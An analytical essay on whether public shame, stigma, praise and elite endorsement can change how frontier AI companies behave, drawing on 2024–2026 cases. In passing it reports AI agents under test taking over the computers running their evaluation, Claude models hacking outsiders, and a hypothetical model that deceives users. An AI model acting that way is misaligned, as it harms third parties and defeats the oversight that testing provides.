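# Whether public shame, prestige and elite pressure can change how AI developers behave

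## How reputation could reach an AI company

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI systems to the Pentagon. Hours earlier, the Trump administration had labelled OpenAI's rival Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for refusing a contract that set no limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Four days later, after complaints from staff and customers, OpenAI was rewriting the agreement to prohibit domestic surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded in a memo that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, 2026).

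The employees and customers who complained had no authority over OpenAI, but they could think worse of it and act on that opinion. Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe hope to use the same mechanism deliberately. They try to make reckless work shameful and caution respectable, and to persuade people whose good opinion the companies want. The question is how far such pressure can change the conduct of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models.

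Whether reputational pressure changes a company's behavior depends a good deal on what the company would have to give up. Publishing a report takes little revenue, time or competitive position, while delaying a model takes a lot of them. OpenAI gave up relatively little in its retreat over the Pentagon, since it kept the contract. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the new wording, which rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed the wording but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons, and legal experts doubted how far anyone could enforce it.

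### Shame, guilt, stigma and prestige

Reputational pressure is any attempt, without legal force, to change how a person or organisation behaves by changing what others think of them. Shame is a person's painful sense that people whose opinions they value think badly of them, and shaming is the attempt to cause it. Executives and researchers can feel shame even though their company cannot. The company can also lose money, staff and favours when its reputation suffers, so pressure may work through feelings, losses, or both.

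Psychologists disagree about what triggers shame. Landers and Sznycer (2022), in *The evolution of shame and its display*, argue that it evolved to limit the damage when discrediting information about a person gets out. In studies they review, some participants in the United States, India and Israel rated how ashamed they would feel of an act such as theft, while others rated how badly they would think of someone who did it. Acts that drew harsher judgements also tended to draw higher ratings of shame. The audience's standing mattered too. In an older experiment, teenage girls who thought they sang badly could earn more by singing for longer, but to avoid the judgement of people who knew better, they stopped sooner in front of "excellent singers" than in front of "poor singers".

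Landers and Sznycer hold that a fall in other people's esteem is enough to cause shame, even in someone who has done nothing wrong. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, argue that a person feels shame only if he shares the judges' standard and accepts that he has fallen short of it. A son who disappoints his parents may dread their reaction without feeling ashamed. If that is right, a chief executive who thinks his critics are mistaken about the dangers of AI may fear bad press without feeling ashamed. That fear gives him a reason to manage the press, but much less reason to change the company's work. Shaming would be most likely to work if it came from people whose standards he already shares, such as his own researchers.

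Miceli and Castelfranchi distinguish guilt from shame by what the person dwells on. A guilty person dwells on responsibility for a harm, and tends to make amends or punish himself. An ashamed person dwells on the gap between what he is and what he wanted to be, and either withdraws or tries harder. People can feel both in private, so the presence of an audience doesn't reliably distinguish them. Fear of a legal penalty requires neither feeling, because a fine costs the same whether or not the company respects the judge.

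Stigma is lasting disgrace attached to a whole occupation or group, whatever an individual member does. In *A General Theory of Organizational Stigma*, Devers, Dewett and colleagues distinguish it from a bad reputation, which reflects what people expect of a particular firm. When a group of people stigmatise a firm, they see it as just another member of a discredited category, such as tobacco producers, and stop paying attention to what makes it different. People outside that group may not share their view. This is a problem for campaigners, because a stigma on AI development gives a company little reason to behave better than its rivals unless good behaviour gets it out of the category. The stigma may well give graduates a reason not to join the industry, though.

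Prestige is respect that people give freely for skill, achievement or standing, and it leads others to listen and imitate. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* follows Henrich and Gil-White in contrasting it with dominance, which is influence gained through fear. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, measured how heavily people rely on prestige. They put 800 participants in groups of ten and asked them to judge whether a display held more blue or yellow dots and then pick a group member to copy. Participants could see how often others had copied each member (the measure of prestige) and how accurate each had been in recent rounds. Prestige carried 0.40 times the weight of accuracy in the choice when the accuracy record covered ten rounds, and 3.35 times when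 it covered only one.

Officials and investors who have to judge claims about AI risk are plausibly closer to the single-round groups, with little direct evidence of who is right. People in those groups relied most on prestige, though it was the poorest guide there, and the researchers found only weak evidence that the prestigious members were more accurate. Anyone who can recruit respected voices may therefore be able to sway officials and investors, but could also mislead them.

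"Elites" here means people with unusual influence over AI companies or governments, such as leading scientists, officials, investors, religious leaders and heads of companies. Many of them have prestige, but some have influence only because they control money or hold office.

### What each audience can withhold

An audience is a group whose opinion can cost the company something. Frontier developers have at least five.

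Staff and recruits can withhold their work, and people who know how to train a frontier model are hard to replace. They can also speak out publicly. During the Pentagon dispute, around 100 OpenAI employees joined 796 at Google in signing an open letter against the government's demands, and one OpenAI researcher's public criticism of the company's deal with the Pentagon drew nearly 500,000 views, according to Geo News' *OpenAI backtracks on Pentagon deal after user revolt, admits move was 'sloppy'*. A company can use financial penalties to discourage such criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit contracts tied departing employees' equity to a promise not to disparage the company. Jacob Hilton, who had left a year earlier, wrote in a post reproduced by Fortune (2024) that he had signed only to avoid losing equity he had already earned.

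Customers can withhold revenue. According to industry data cited by Geo News, uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped by 295% on the day after the Pentagon deal, and Claude, Anthropic's assistant, rose to the top of Apple's App Store chart. The percentage may overstate the damage, because it covers a single day, Geo News does not give the usual number of uninstalls, and losing users who pay nothing does not reduce subscription revenue. Companies that build their own software on a developer's models probably matter more to its income, and a public boycott affects them only indirectly.

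Investors can withhold capital, or ask for more in return for it. Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* describes public opinion and commercial confidence as key to both companies' planned share listings, and so to the computing power they want to buy. But investors mostly care about reputation because it affects returns, so they may favour caution when a product could embarrass the company but oppose it when it would delay a release. OpenAI's investors objected that a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT, which the company shelved in 2026, carried too much risk for the reward, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

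Scientific peers have the least financial leverage over AI companies, but they can withhold esteem, collaboration and endorsement. Many of the people who build frontier models come from the same research community, and if Landers and Sznycer are right, contempt from a skilled audience should hurt them more than contempt from strangers. Experts who advise a company can also refuse to endorse its plans. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the erotic mode, and one member warned that the company risked building a "sexy suicide coach".

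Officials can withhold contracts, permits and goodwill. They also have legal powers that customers lack, so it is often impossible to separate the effect of their disapproval from the effect of a legal threat. New York's mayor and other politicians attacked a Google policy that would have cut pupils off from its search engine if their schools banned AI. Google tried to retreat from the policy a day later, in November 2026, as Yildirim described in *Google Tries to Walk Back Controversial School AI Policy Following Political Backlash* (2026). Tyler Johnston, who worked on animal welfare campaigns before turning to AI, saw a similar opportunity in OpenAI's attempt to convert from a nonprofit. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, he urged people to write to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were already investigating. He did not expect them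 to block the conversion, but thought their scrutiny could change its terms.

Officials can also push against caution. In the Pentagon dispute, they punished the company that insisted on limits, while employees and customers rewarded it.

### When a company gives in

Johnston has proposed a simple rule for predicting what a company will do under pressure. He put it in a comment on Jamie Harris's *Corporate campaigns work* (2023), a post that recommended the methods of animal welfare campaigners to people worried about AI. A company yields when

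expected cost of holding out ≥ cost of yielding.

He offered this as a guess from experience, without statistics. Similarly, Luders (2012), in the *Conclusion* to a book on why social movements succeed or fail, predicts a target's response by comparing the sizes of two costs that a movement imposes on it.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. Suppose critics want a developer to publish a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Writing it costs $0.5 million in staff time, and revealing the details to competitors costs another $1.5 million, for a total of $2 million. If the company refuses, it has a 10% risk of losing a $30 million contract and a 25% risk of losing a researcher who would cost $2 million to replace. The expected cost of refusing is 0.10 × 30 + 0.25 × 2 = $3.5 million, which is more than the cost of publishing,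 so the company publishes.

Now suppose, again with invented figures, that critics want a three-month delay to a model that would earn $300 million a month. The delay would cost $900 million in lost earnings, plus an expected $200 million from a 20% risk of losing customers worth $1 billion to a rival, for a total of $1.1 billion. The campaign is much stronger than before, so releasing on time carries a 10% risk of losing contracts worth $500 million (an expected loss of $50 million), a 20% risk of losing a team that would cost $200 million to replace ($40 million), and $60 million in cancelled subscriptions, for a total of $150 million. The company releases on time, and these losses would have to be more than seven times as large to change its decision.

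An audience with enough money to withhold could make holding out more expensive than yielding. For example, an added 10% risk that the company's share listing raises $12 billion less would bring the expected cost of holding out to $1.35 billion, which is more than the cost of the delay. Costly concessions are therefore possible under the rule, but they depend on whether someone with billions to withhold sides with caution and on how much yielding costs. Johnston suspects that the cost of yielding may have no upper bound in a race for AI.

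Reputational harm gives a company a reason to yield only if yielding would end it. If critics attack just as hard after a concession, the company suffers the same harm either way and can ignore it when deciding whether to concede. This is part of why Johnston wants campaigners to offer praise as well as blame.

Johnston himself called the rule an oversimplification. He wrote that companies are full of people who act for reasons other than profit, and that a company may refuse a demand that would take little to meet because it does not want to look like an easy target for the next one. An executive who privately agrees with the critics may give in early, while one who believes the world is safer if his company gets there first may hold out at a loss. Reactions to shame are just as unpredictable. Landers and Sznycer list blame-shifting, scapegoating and aggression among them, along with apology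 and self-improvement. A chief executive bears his own embarrassment, while shareholders bear most of the cost of a delay, so he might concede more than the company's financial interests would justify. He might not do so if much of his own wealth is in the company's shares.

### How to tell whether pressure worked

A company that changes course after criticism may have done so for other reasons. Four tests help determine whether the criticism caused the change, and OpenAI's exit contracts show how they work.

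The change should come soon after the pressure. Vox reported on the contracts in May 2024. Within days Altman had apologised, saying he was "genuinely embarrassed", and by 23 May OpenAI had removed the clause from its standard contract and was releasing most former employees from it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Close timing can also mislead. In November 2026 OpenAI announced promises on data centres' electricity costs, noise and water, two days after American voters had backed restrictions on building them, as Gil noted in *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* (2026). The company is unlikely to have drafted all of those promises in two days. It may have been responding to the local opposition behind the vote, and may have had the announcement ready whatever the result.

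Memos, minutes and testimony from inside the company are better evidence of why it acted than its press statements. Altman's professed embarrassment is also evidence, but it is weaker because he had the most to gain from sounding sorry.

*Rival explanations.* Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had noticed the clause about a month earlier, according to Vox's reporting as relayed by Business Insider. If so, OpenAI might have dropped it anyway. But the wording had been standard since 2019, and OpenAI offered a public remedy only after the story ran, so exposure most likely determined the speed and breadth of the change, though perhaps not its direction. The case of the erotic chatbot is harder to interpret. Advisers, employees and investors all objected, but OpenAI's age check was also misclassifying about 12% of minors as adults, and the company was shifting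 towards productivity tools. Outsiders can't tell which of these factors was decisive.

If companies that faced no pressure made the same change at the same time, something other than pressure probably explains it. For the exit contracts, the useful comparison is with other developers that had similar clauses, to see whether they dropped them unprompted. Even a good comparison can understate the effect of pressure, since a company may change its behavior after seeing pressure hurt a rival.

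Known successes are also a biased sample. Campaigners choose targets they think they can move, time their campaigns to suit, and publicise their wins. A company that ignores a petition seldom makes the news for it. Some bias runs the other way, because executives who give in privately don't want people to know that pressure works on them. Even so, a list of famous climbdowns cannot show how often pressure succeeds.

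People who agree on all of this can disagree about how to act on it. Some want to stigmatise the whole business of building frontier AI. Others prefer conditional blame, which means criticising a particular act, then withdrawing the criticism or giving the company credit once it corrects the act. A third group would rather use prestige to win over influential people, because companies and governments listen to those they respect. Sceptics answer that reputation is too weak to make a frontier developer give up anything significant unless the law backs it up.

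## The case for public blame, of the whole trade or of particular acts

People who call the building of frontier AI shameful want it to stop, and a company can't satisfy them by doing the same work more carefully. People who call a company's latest decision shameful can sound much like them, but they want the company to reverse that decision and can drop the complaint once it does.

### Stigma on the whole trade

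The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a detailed argument about stigma in an entry to a 2023 essay contest. The contest was about whether anyone would, by 2043, develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people. He argued that forecasters mostly treated technical difficulty as the main uncertainty and assumed that talent and money would keep flowing in. Miller thought the talent and money were the weak point, because the public could turn against the people who supplied them.

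Miller argued that people tend to see whatever hurts them as evil, and he expected AI to hurt or disgust a great many of them within twenty years. He expected language models to put lawyers, accountants, programmers and other educated people out of work between five and twenty years from 2023, and such people have the time, savings and political habits to organise. He also predicted outrage over sexual uses, such as erotic chatbots modelled on somebody's neighbour or former lover, and over violence, such as terrorists using drones that recognise faces. None of these harms requires AGI. Campaigners could also build on an existing fear, because novels and films have been warning people about artificial minds since *Frankenstein*.

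Anger then has to become stigma. Miller meant that people would regard AI researchers as morally tainted, so that parents would disown them and landlords would turn them away. This goes well beyond AI research becoming a slightly less desirable career. Taint also spreads by contact, so a small AI team could pass it to the large corporation that owned the team, and the corporation could pass it to its shareholders.

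In Miller's account, stigma slows AI by cutting off what the work needs, and the supply of talent is especially vulnerable. Researchers in fields such as behaviour genetics have faced hostility for decades, and those who remain can bear it. AI researchers are used to admiration, and many could move to well-paid jobs in gaming or cybersecurity, so Miller thought most might leave.

He expected investors to apply to AI the ethical screens that some already use to avoid tobacco, weapons and gambling. Falling share prices might then force a company such as Microsoft or Google to close or sell its AI business. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, banking and legal services would withdraw to protect their reputations. Governments would find it easier to legislate; public revulsion came before the international bans on chemical weapons and the bans on human cloning. A hostile public would also do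 much of the enforcement, because people would report a secret AGI project as they would report human trafficking.

Early readers found weak points in the argument. One said that, by Miller's reasoning about sex, governments should have banned the internet and video games by now. The same reader thought too much money was at stake, because a slightly better language model is useful in almost every business, whereas human cloning offered companies uncertain and distant gains. Miller answered that the benefits of AGI were speculative, that other fields had promised a great deal before stigma crushed them, and that a public that loathed AI would stop believing in its benefits. He thought a few million committed and influential people would be enough, since they would far outnumber the AI industry. But he said he was very uncertain whether anyone could organise moral instincts on a global scale.

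In 2023 Miller predicted a backlash without taking a position on whether it would be good, but he later called for one. His main argument was that nobody will believe critics mean it when they say a company is endangering everyone's children but treat its staff as friends. He wanted critics to denounce the AGI industry's leaders, researchers, investors and defenders as evil and to ostracise them. Critics should then offer them redemption, he argued, if they blow the whistle on their former employers and join the opposition. Individuals can therefore escape the stigma by leaving the industry, but good behaviour would not remove it from a company that stays.

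One critic agreed that the work was evil and wanted people to say so, but without calling the workers evil. Calling a person evil, he argued, closes off conversation and makes it harder for that person to change his mind gradually. Miller replied that a decade of friendly conversation had failed, and that high salaries had led people to ignore their own qualms.

An alignment researcher at OpenAI, whose job is to make AI systems behave as people intend, also replied. He was one of the people the stigma was meant to deter, and he said it did not make him want to deal with its advocates, especially those who brought up Nazis. As a target, he had an obvious motive to say that attacks don't work, but his answer fits Miceli and Castelfranchi's view that people feel shame only if they accept the judgment against them. He did the job because he took the risk from AI very seriously, and critics who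 shared his worry had not persuaded him that his work was wrong.

A narrower proposal from 2022 was that people should frown upon massive scaling, which means making models more capable by training them with far more computing power. A company could avoid this kind of disgrace by giving up scaling, and it could still do other AI research. That would be a heavy sacrifice for a frontier developer, since scaling is a large part of how it stays at the frontier.

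### Miller's forecast in late 2026

The public mood has turned roughly as Miller expected. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin cites figures from after the November 2026 elections showing that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and Republicans are almost as likely as Democrats to say so. Wiblin thinks AI was maybe the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash among voters, and not one of the top three issues in the election.

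Those questions measure worry about AI and support for rules, not stigma. Someone can want AI to slow down and still be proud that their daughter works at Google. To test Miller's second step, a pollster would have to ask whether people would be ashamed of a relative who built frontier models, or would refuse to rent a flat to someone who did.

The backlash also had different triggers from the ones Miller stressed. Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Calls for a slowdown from the heads of the AI companies then added to it. Public feeling was also changing fast after that summer's Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. One of Miller's readers had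 objected in 2023 that a backlash would focus on the misuse of narrow systems and miss the greater danger, but much of the alarm in 2026 was about that danger.

The evidence on talent is mixed. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi describes a growing group of employees who have quit in protest. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said that the companies were not being nearly careful enough. But Coxon and Robinson both said they left because of their own judgement of the danger or of the companies' conduct, and neither said that his neighbours had shamed him into it. Hostile opinion may have made it easier to leave, but a resignation letter is unlikely to show that.

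Resignations also slow a company down only if many people leave or those who leave are hard to replace. Suppose a developer has 1,000 qualified applicants for 100 posts. Stigma could drive away half the applicants and the developer would still fill every post. The developer would be hurt only if it lost the few researchers whose skills it can't find elsewhere, and it could offer them more pay.

Funding has continued. Anthropic offered its shares to the public in November 2026, and Zvi's *AI #195* listed a protest at the company for the same day. A share offering is a good test of Miller's prediction about funding because investors with qualms can refuse to buy, though it can't show how much more investors might have paid without the protests. Suppliers are not shunning the company either. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, counts its $500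 billion in deals for computing power among his objections to it.

Established firms don't seem to fear stigma by association either. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release because it could find security flaws in every major operating system. Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia joined a private group to help fix the flaws. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) treats that arrangement as a failure of public oversight. The arrangement also matters for Miller's forecast, because a large bank and a leading chip supplier were willing to be publicly associated with it.

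The law has changed somewhat more. California, Illinois and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but these mainly concern matters such as safety plans, outside evaluations and incident reports, and none of them forbids building AGI.

People have become angry, as the argument assumed, but their anger has not led to a loss of resources for developers. The differences between AI and the fields Miller compared it to may explain why. Behaviour genetics and intelligence research depend heavily on universities and grant committees, which can easily drop an embarrassing project. A frontier developer earns money from customers who use its product, including some who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. Miller thought stigma would destroy belief in AI's benefits, but that is harder once millions of people have the product on their phones.

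His deadline is 2043, and the window he gave for mass unemployment to cause a backlash opens only in 2028, so he could still turn out to be right. But AI may advance too quickly for a backlash to slow it. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster progress in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that focuses on AI risk. The charity separately puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at more than 50%. If AGI did arrive by then, a stigma that took hold in 2040 would be too late to delay it.

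Miller also assumed in 2023 that the United States was the only serious contender, which put the burden of stopping on American companies. 80,000 Hours estimated that by November 2026 China's best models were only about six months behind, and stigma in the United States has no obvious influence on engineers in China. Part of his argument still holds, because Chinese developers have made much of their progress by using American chips and copying American models. If stigma slowed the American companies, it would probably slow the Chinese ones too.

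### Blame for particular acts

Late in 2026 Wiblin argued for holding AI companies to account without requiring anyone to despise the industry. He wants staff to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He wants journalists to uncover what the public has a right to know, experts to explain exactly what a company did and why it was wrong, and advocates to make sure people hear about it. He calls the record of this work "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort that has gone into it".

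He gives two reasons why it works. Many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, so a good argument can win them over. And the companies compete fiercely for talent, so they fear that staff will decide they are working for the bad guys. Both reasons assume that employees are decent and open to persuasion, whereas Miller thinks money has dulled their consciences. Wiblin also argues that AI is moving so fast that there will often be no time to wait for a government to act, while public and expert outrage can arrive within days.

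His complaints are specific. He attacked OpenAI for firing three safety researchers on what he considered weak evidence, and Google DeepMind for contracts that bar staff for life from criticising anything Google does. When he criticised a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated, he granted that the company's motive was understandable, suggested an amendment, and asked its employees to press for something better. A company could address any of these complaints and still build models.

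OpenAI's retreat over its exit contracts in 2024, after a journalist exposed them, fits Wiblin's account well. But one would expect modest effort to achieve a lot at the start of any campaign, when there are plenty of abuses that a company can easily correct. Ten times the effort wouldn't necessarily win a concession ten times as hard for the company to make. Wiblin's own examples also suggest that exposure has been better at correcting misconduct than at deterring it. Google DeepMind's contracts came to light more than two years after the OpenAI scandal, which had evidently not led Google to drop them.

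The mechanism may also be weakening, because it depends on companies needing their staff. In an earlier appeal, which 80,000 Hours summarises, Wiblin told employees of frontier developers that they had "an ever-shrinking window to organise as a group and shape events". If AI systems take over more of the research, a threat to resign will put less pressure on the company.

A more basic objection is that the people in charge may be the wrong target. *Persuasion* blames a broken incentive structure. Each company reasons that if it doesn't build the technology, someone else will, and the market rewards those who pursue progress now and worry about the consequences later. If that is right, shaming one chief executive out of his job achieves little, because his successor will face the same market. The objection is weaker against blame for particular acts than against blame for character. A public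 scandal over a reckless act changes the company's incentives, because it gives the chief executive and any successor more reason to avoid that act. But this deterrent has to be large compared with what the company gains by racing, and for many decisions it isn't.

### Whether to praise a company that improves

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a small group that campaigns over AI companies' conduct, has warned fellow campaigners that if they punish partial progress, companies will learn to hide it. His example was advertising that quotes the heads of AI companies on the risk of human extinction. Such quotations persuade people because the speakers had a commercial interest in saying the opposite. But using an executive's candour against him gives other executives a reason to keep quiet, since those who never mention the danger can't be quoted on it.

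Some invented numbers make the incentive clearer. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its new model sometimes deceives users. If it publishes the finding, the resulting criticism loses it $3 million in business. If it keeps quiet, critics can complain only about secrecy in general, which costs it $1 million. There is also a 10% chance that an employee leaks the finding, and the scandal would cost a further $8 million. The expected cost of silence is therefore $1 million + 0.10 × $8 million = $1.8 million, so the company keeps quiet. It might even stop running such tests, so that there are no findings to leak.

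Critics can change that decision in two ways. The first is to give the company credit for its honesty while still demanding a repair. If that halves the damage from publishing, to $1.5 million, publishing becomes the cheaper choice. The second is to make leaks more likely. With a 30% chance of a leak, silence costs 1 + 0.30 × 8 = $3.4 million, more than the $3 million that publishing costs without any credit. Johnston's advice would lower the cost of publishing, and the investigators and whistleblowers Wiblin wants would raise the cost of silence, so the two efforts don't conflict.

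They can interfere with each other when critics are careless about what they punish. In his attack on Anthropic's bill, Wiblin cited chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly" to show that the bill didn't match its sponsor's stated beliefs. That is a fair point, and it penalises inconsistency more than candour. But Amodei could avoid the embarrassment either by supporting a stronger bill or by never giving a number again.

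So far the heads of AI companies have kept speaking out, and several called for a slowdown in September 2026, at the height of the public alarm. Perhaps candour brings rewards that outweigh the harm from the adverts. Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes the dangers seriously, and that reputation presumably helps it recruit people who do too. Johnston's warning may apply more strongly to dull admissions that improve nobody's reputation, such as a failed test or a missed deadline in a safety plan.

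A public exchange in October 2026 shows how hard it is to decide what deserves praise. Nathan Calvin asked what sort of company Anthropic really was and listed nine grievances, which Zvi reproduced alongside Amodei's reply. Four of them were that Anthropic was designing its own chips, buying computing power on a vast scale, letting its Claude models lead 26% of its development tasks and spending heavily on AI that speeds up AI research. The company could remedy those only by ceasing to compete. The other five were particular acts and statements. One was a letter telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as a result of misconfiguration. Anthropic had since walked the letter back, and critics who practise conditional blame would give it some credit for that. They can't do the same for the computing deals, because Anthropic has no intention of cancelling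 them.

Amodei answered with a list of his own, which included Anthropic's support for a California safety law, its delay of Mythos, its dispute with the Pentagon, its refusal to sell to companies based in China and its contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Zvi agreed that the company had given up a good deal in doing these things, though he thought other considerations had left it little choice in several cases. He warmly praised Amodei for replying at length and, in the same piece, went on criticising the bill. Outsiders cannot tell whether the praise made Anthropic any more willing to improve the bill.

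Anyone who accepts Miller's argument would see all this credit as a mistake. Praising a company for a careful release implies that a release can be acceptable, and it gives talented people a reason to join the company. The more responsible a developer looks, the more it weakens the stigma on the trade. Conditional blame, by contrast, works only if some companies look better than others, because the comparison gives the ones that look worse something to lose.

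Friendly and hostile campaigners can try to split the work. The hostile group puts pressure on the company if it refuses, while the friendly one helps it work out what it could concede and vouches for it afterwards. Under Johnston's rule, this works only if the hostile group eases off when the company delivers. Campaigners who want abolition can't do that in good faith. They may still help by accident, since a request to publish some test results sounds modest beside a demand to close the company. The OpenAI researcher who answered Miller suspected instead that radicals often set back their own causes, citing animal rights and climate change.

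### Whether safety staff share the blame

The two views also conflict over people who do safety work at AI companies. One critic asked why 80,000 Hours, which warns of catastrophe from AI, advertises jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. A staff member answered that its policy was not to list capabilities roles, which make models more powerful. This answer assumes that safety work can be separated from capabilities work.

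*Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that this work does more harm than good. Methods for inspecting and steering a model also make it a better product, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Companies also change under competitive pressure. OpenAI set up a commercial company and partnered with Microsoft, while Anthropic pitched investors on a model ten times more capable. An employee who joined to do safety research may find that his managers want something else, and he can then comply or lose his job.

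Another sceptic was willing to make an exception and support employees who narrowed the uses of AI systems. Engineers in other industries make a machine safe by first specifying what it is for, where it will run and who will operate it. He doubted that AI companies would let their employees do the same, because the companies want to sell a system that does everything for everyone. Without the power to set such limits, he thought, safety staff risk having only a ceremonial role.

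Two people who work at AI companies see it differently. Rohin Shah, who leads safety research at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that the companies' own safety teams probably have more influence than anyone else on the technical safety of AI systems. He said the hard part is implementation, which an outsider with a good idea can't do. A safety feature in Google's Gemini models has to fit with hundreds of other constraints, and changing one has unpredictable effects on the rest. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a competitive frontier company. He also thinks that outside groups can do as much good. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, so he has a large financial stake in the company.

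Much depends on what would happen if safety staff left. If the company would release the same model on the same day with weaker safeguards, their departure would make things worse. But if it needs them to reassure officials and attract recruits, their presence helps it go faster. The same researcher can easily be strengthening the safeguards and speeding the company up, and she is badly placed to judge which effect is larger while the company is paying her.

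Wiblin wants employees of AI developers to keep reassessing their jobs. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his appeal, he asks them to consider whether their role either delays recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, or makes it less likely to go badly. He thinks that helping with capabilities looks worse than it used to, and that there is less and less need for people to help with purely commercial work. On this view, an employee can become complicit while doing the same work as before, because the danger has grown.

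Freedom to speak is another way to judge an employer. One writer suggested that safety researchers who appear on podcasts should say, at the beginning or end, that the industry's present course is insane. If a company would fire someone for that, he argued, contributing to the company is substantially worse than taking the next best job. Google DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism looks bad by this standard. OpenAI's firing of three researchers is harder to judge. They said the company gave each of them a different reason in simultaneous meetings. OpenAI later cited a larger breach of trust without specifying what it was, and the Wall Street Journal traced the firings to an investigation into leaks.

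Miller regards even safety staff at these companies as doing public relations for a reckless industry. Yet the redemption he offers begins with whistleblowing, which only people who have worked inside can do. David Robinson's job at OpenAI was writing the safety reports that accompanied its launches. By Miller's standard, that work counted against him until he resigned. But having someone in that job was useful for the kind of campaign Wiblin wants, because he could later describe the company's culture from experience.

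## The view that influential people should be won over through prestige

Some people who fear advanced AI would rather make caution respectable than make developing it shameful. They try to persuade scientists, officials, generals and religious leaders to say publicly that the danger is real. Companies and governments listen to such people, and so do insiders who keep their doubts private.

### How an endorsement spreads

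Few officials or investors can check for themselves whether AI might escape human control, so they look at who believes it. They rely on prestige because they have little other evidence, as participants did in the experiment with coloured dots. A senator who is new to the subject can take a Nobel laureate's signature as a sign that the idea isn't mad, even if the prize was for an unrelated field such as economics.

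Respected endorsers also make it less risky for others to agree in public. 9to5Mac (2023) reported that AI experts had kept their fears private because they expected ridicule, and that a joint statement gave them "safety in numbers and in reputation". A professor who would look like a crank if he spoke alone looks ordinary when he signs beside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks.

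A statement with many signatories shows people with private doubts that others share them. Dan Hendrycks, whose nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, organised the *Statement on AI Risk*, called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers". The statement lists creating "common knowledge" as one of its aims. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. Without that knowledge, worried researchers can all stay silent if each thinks the others are calm.

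A few respected endorsers might be enough to get many officials to speak publicly. Suppose ten officials all privately worry about AI. The first would say so in public if two other people already had, the second would want three, and so on up to the tenth, who would want eleven. Left alone, all ten stay quiet. If two respected scientists speak, the first official joins them, which makes three speakers and brings in the second, and eventually all ten have spoken. If only one scientist speaks, nobody follows. An open letter helps because its organisers publish many names on the same day, so nobody has to go first. But the ten officials have only become willing to voice an opinion they already held, and they have not yet done anything that costs a developer money.

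### Speaking as though the concern is sensible

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI. He thinks many people worried about AI undermine this effect by the way they talk. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that listeners are good at picking up social cues. They treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if he presents it as an obvious and serious threat. Soares also tells speakers to use the prestige already on their side by asking a dismissive listener what he knows that the Nobel laureates and the most cited researchers don't.

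He describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official had a bigger worry, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could wipe out humanity and that the process might start within three years.

Soares adds, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, that talking about other topics instead tends to backfire. People are good at spotting evasion, and someone who fears extinction but talks about deepfakes will seem confused or not quite honest.

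Soares and a friend who helped draft California's SB 1047 drew opposite lessons from its defeat. The bill would have required AI companies to file yearly safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The friend concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors, because people who expected AI to kill everyone would have asked for more than yearly reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

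One reader objected that a speaker shouldn't treat a claim as obvious when it isn't obvious to the listener, who may wonder whether the speaker thinks he is an idiot and will find it harder to disagree. Soares replied that he wanted people to state their real concern plainly, not to feign certainty. Another reader, who disagrees with Soares about much else, thought the advice also suited people with milder views. Someone who believes only that the risk is real and that society should do more about it can say so without embarrassment.

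### From a research letter to an encyclical

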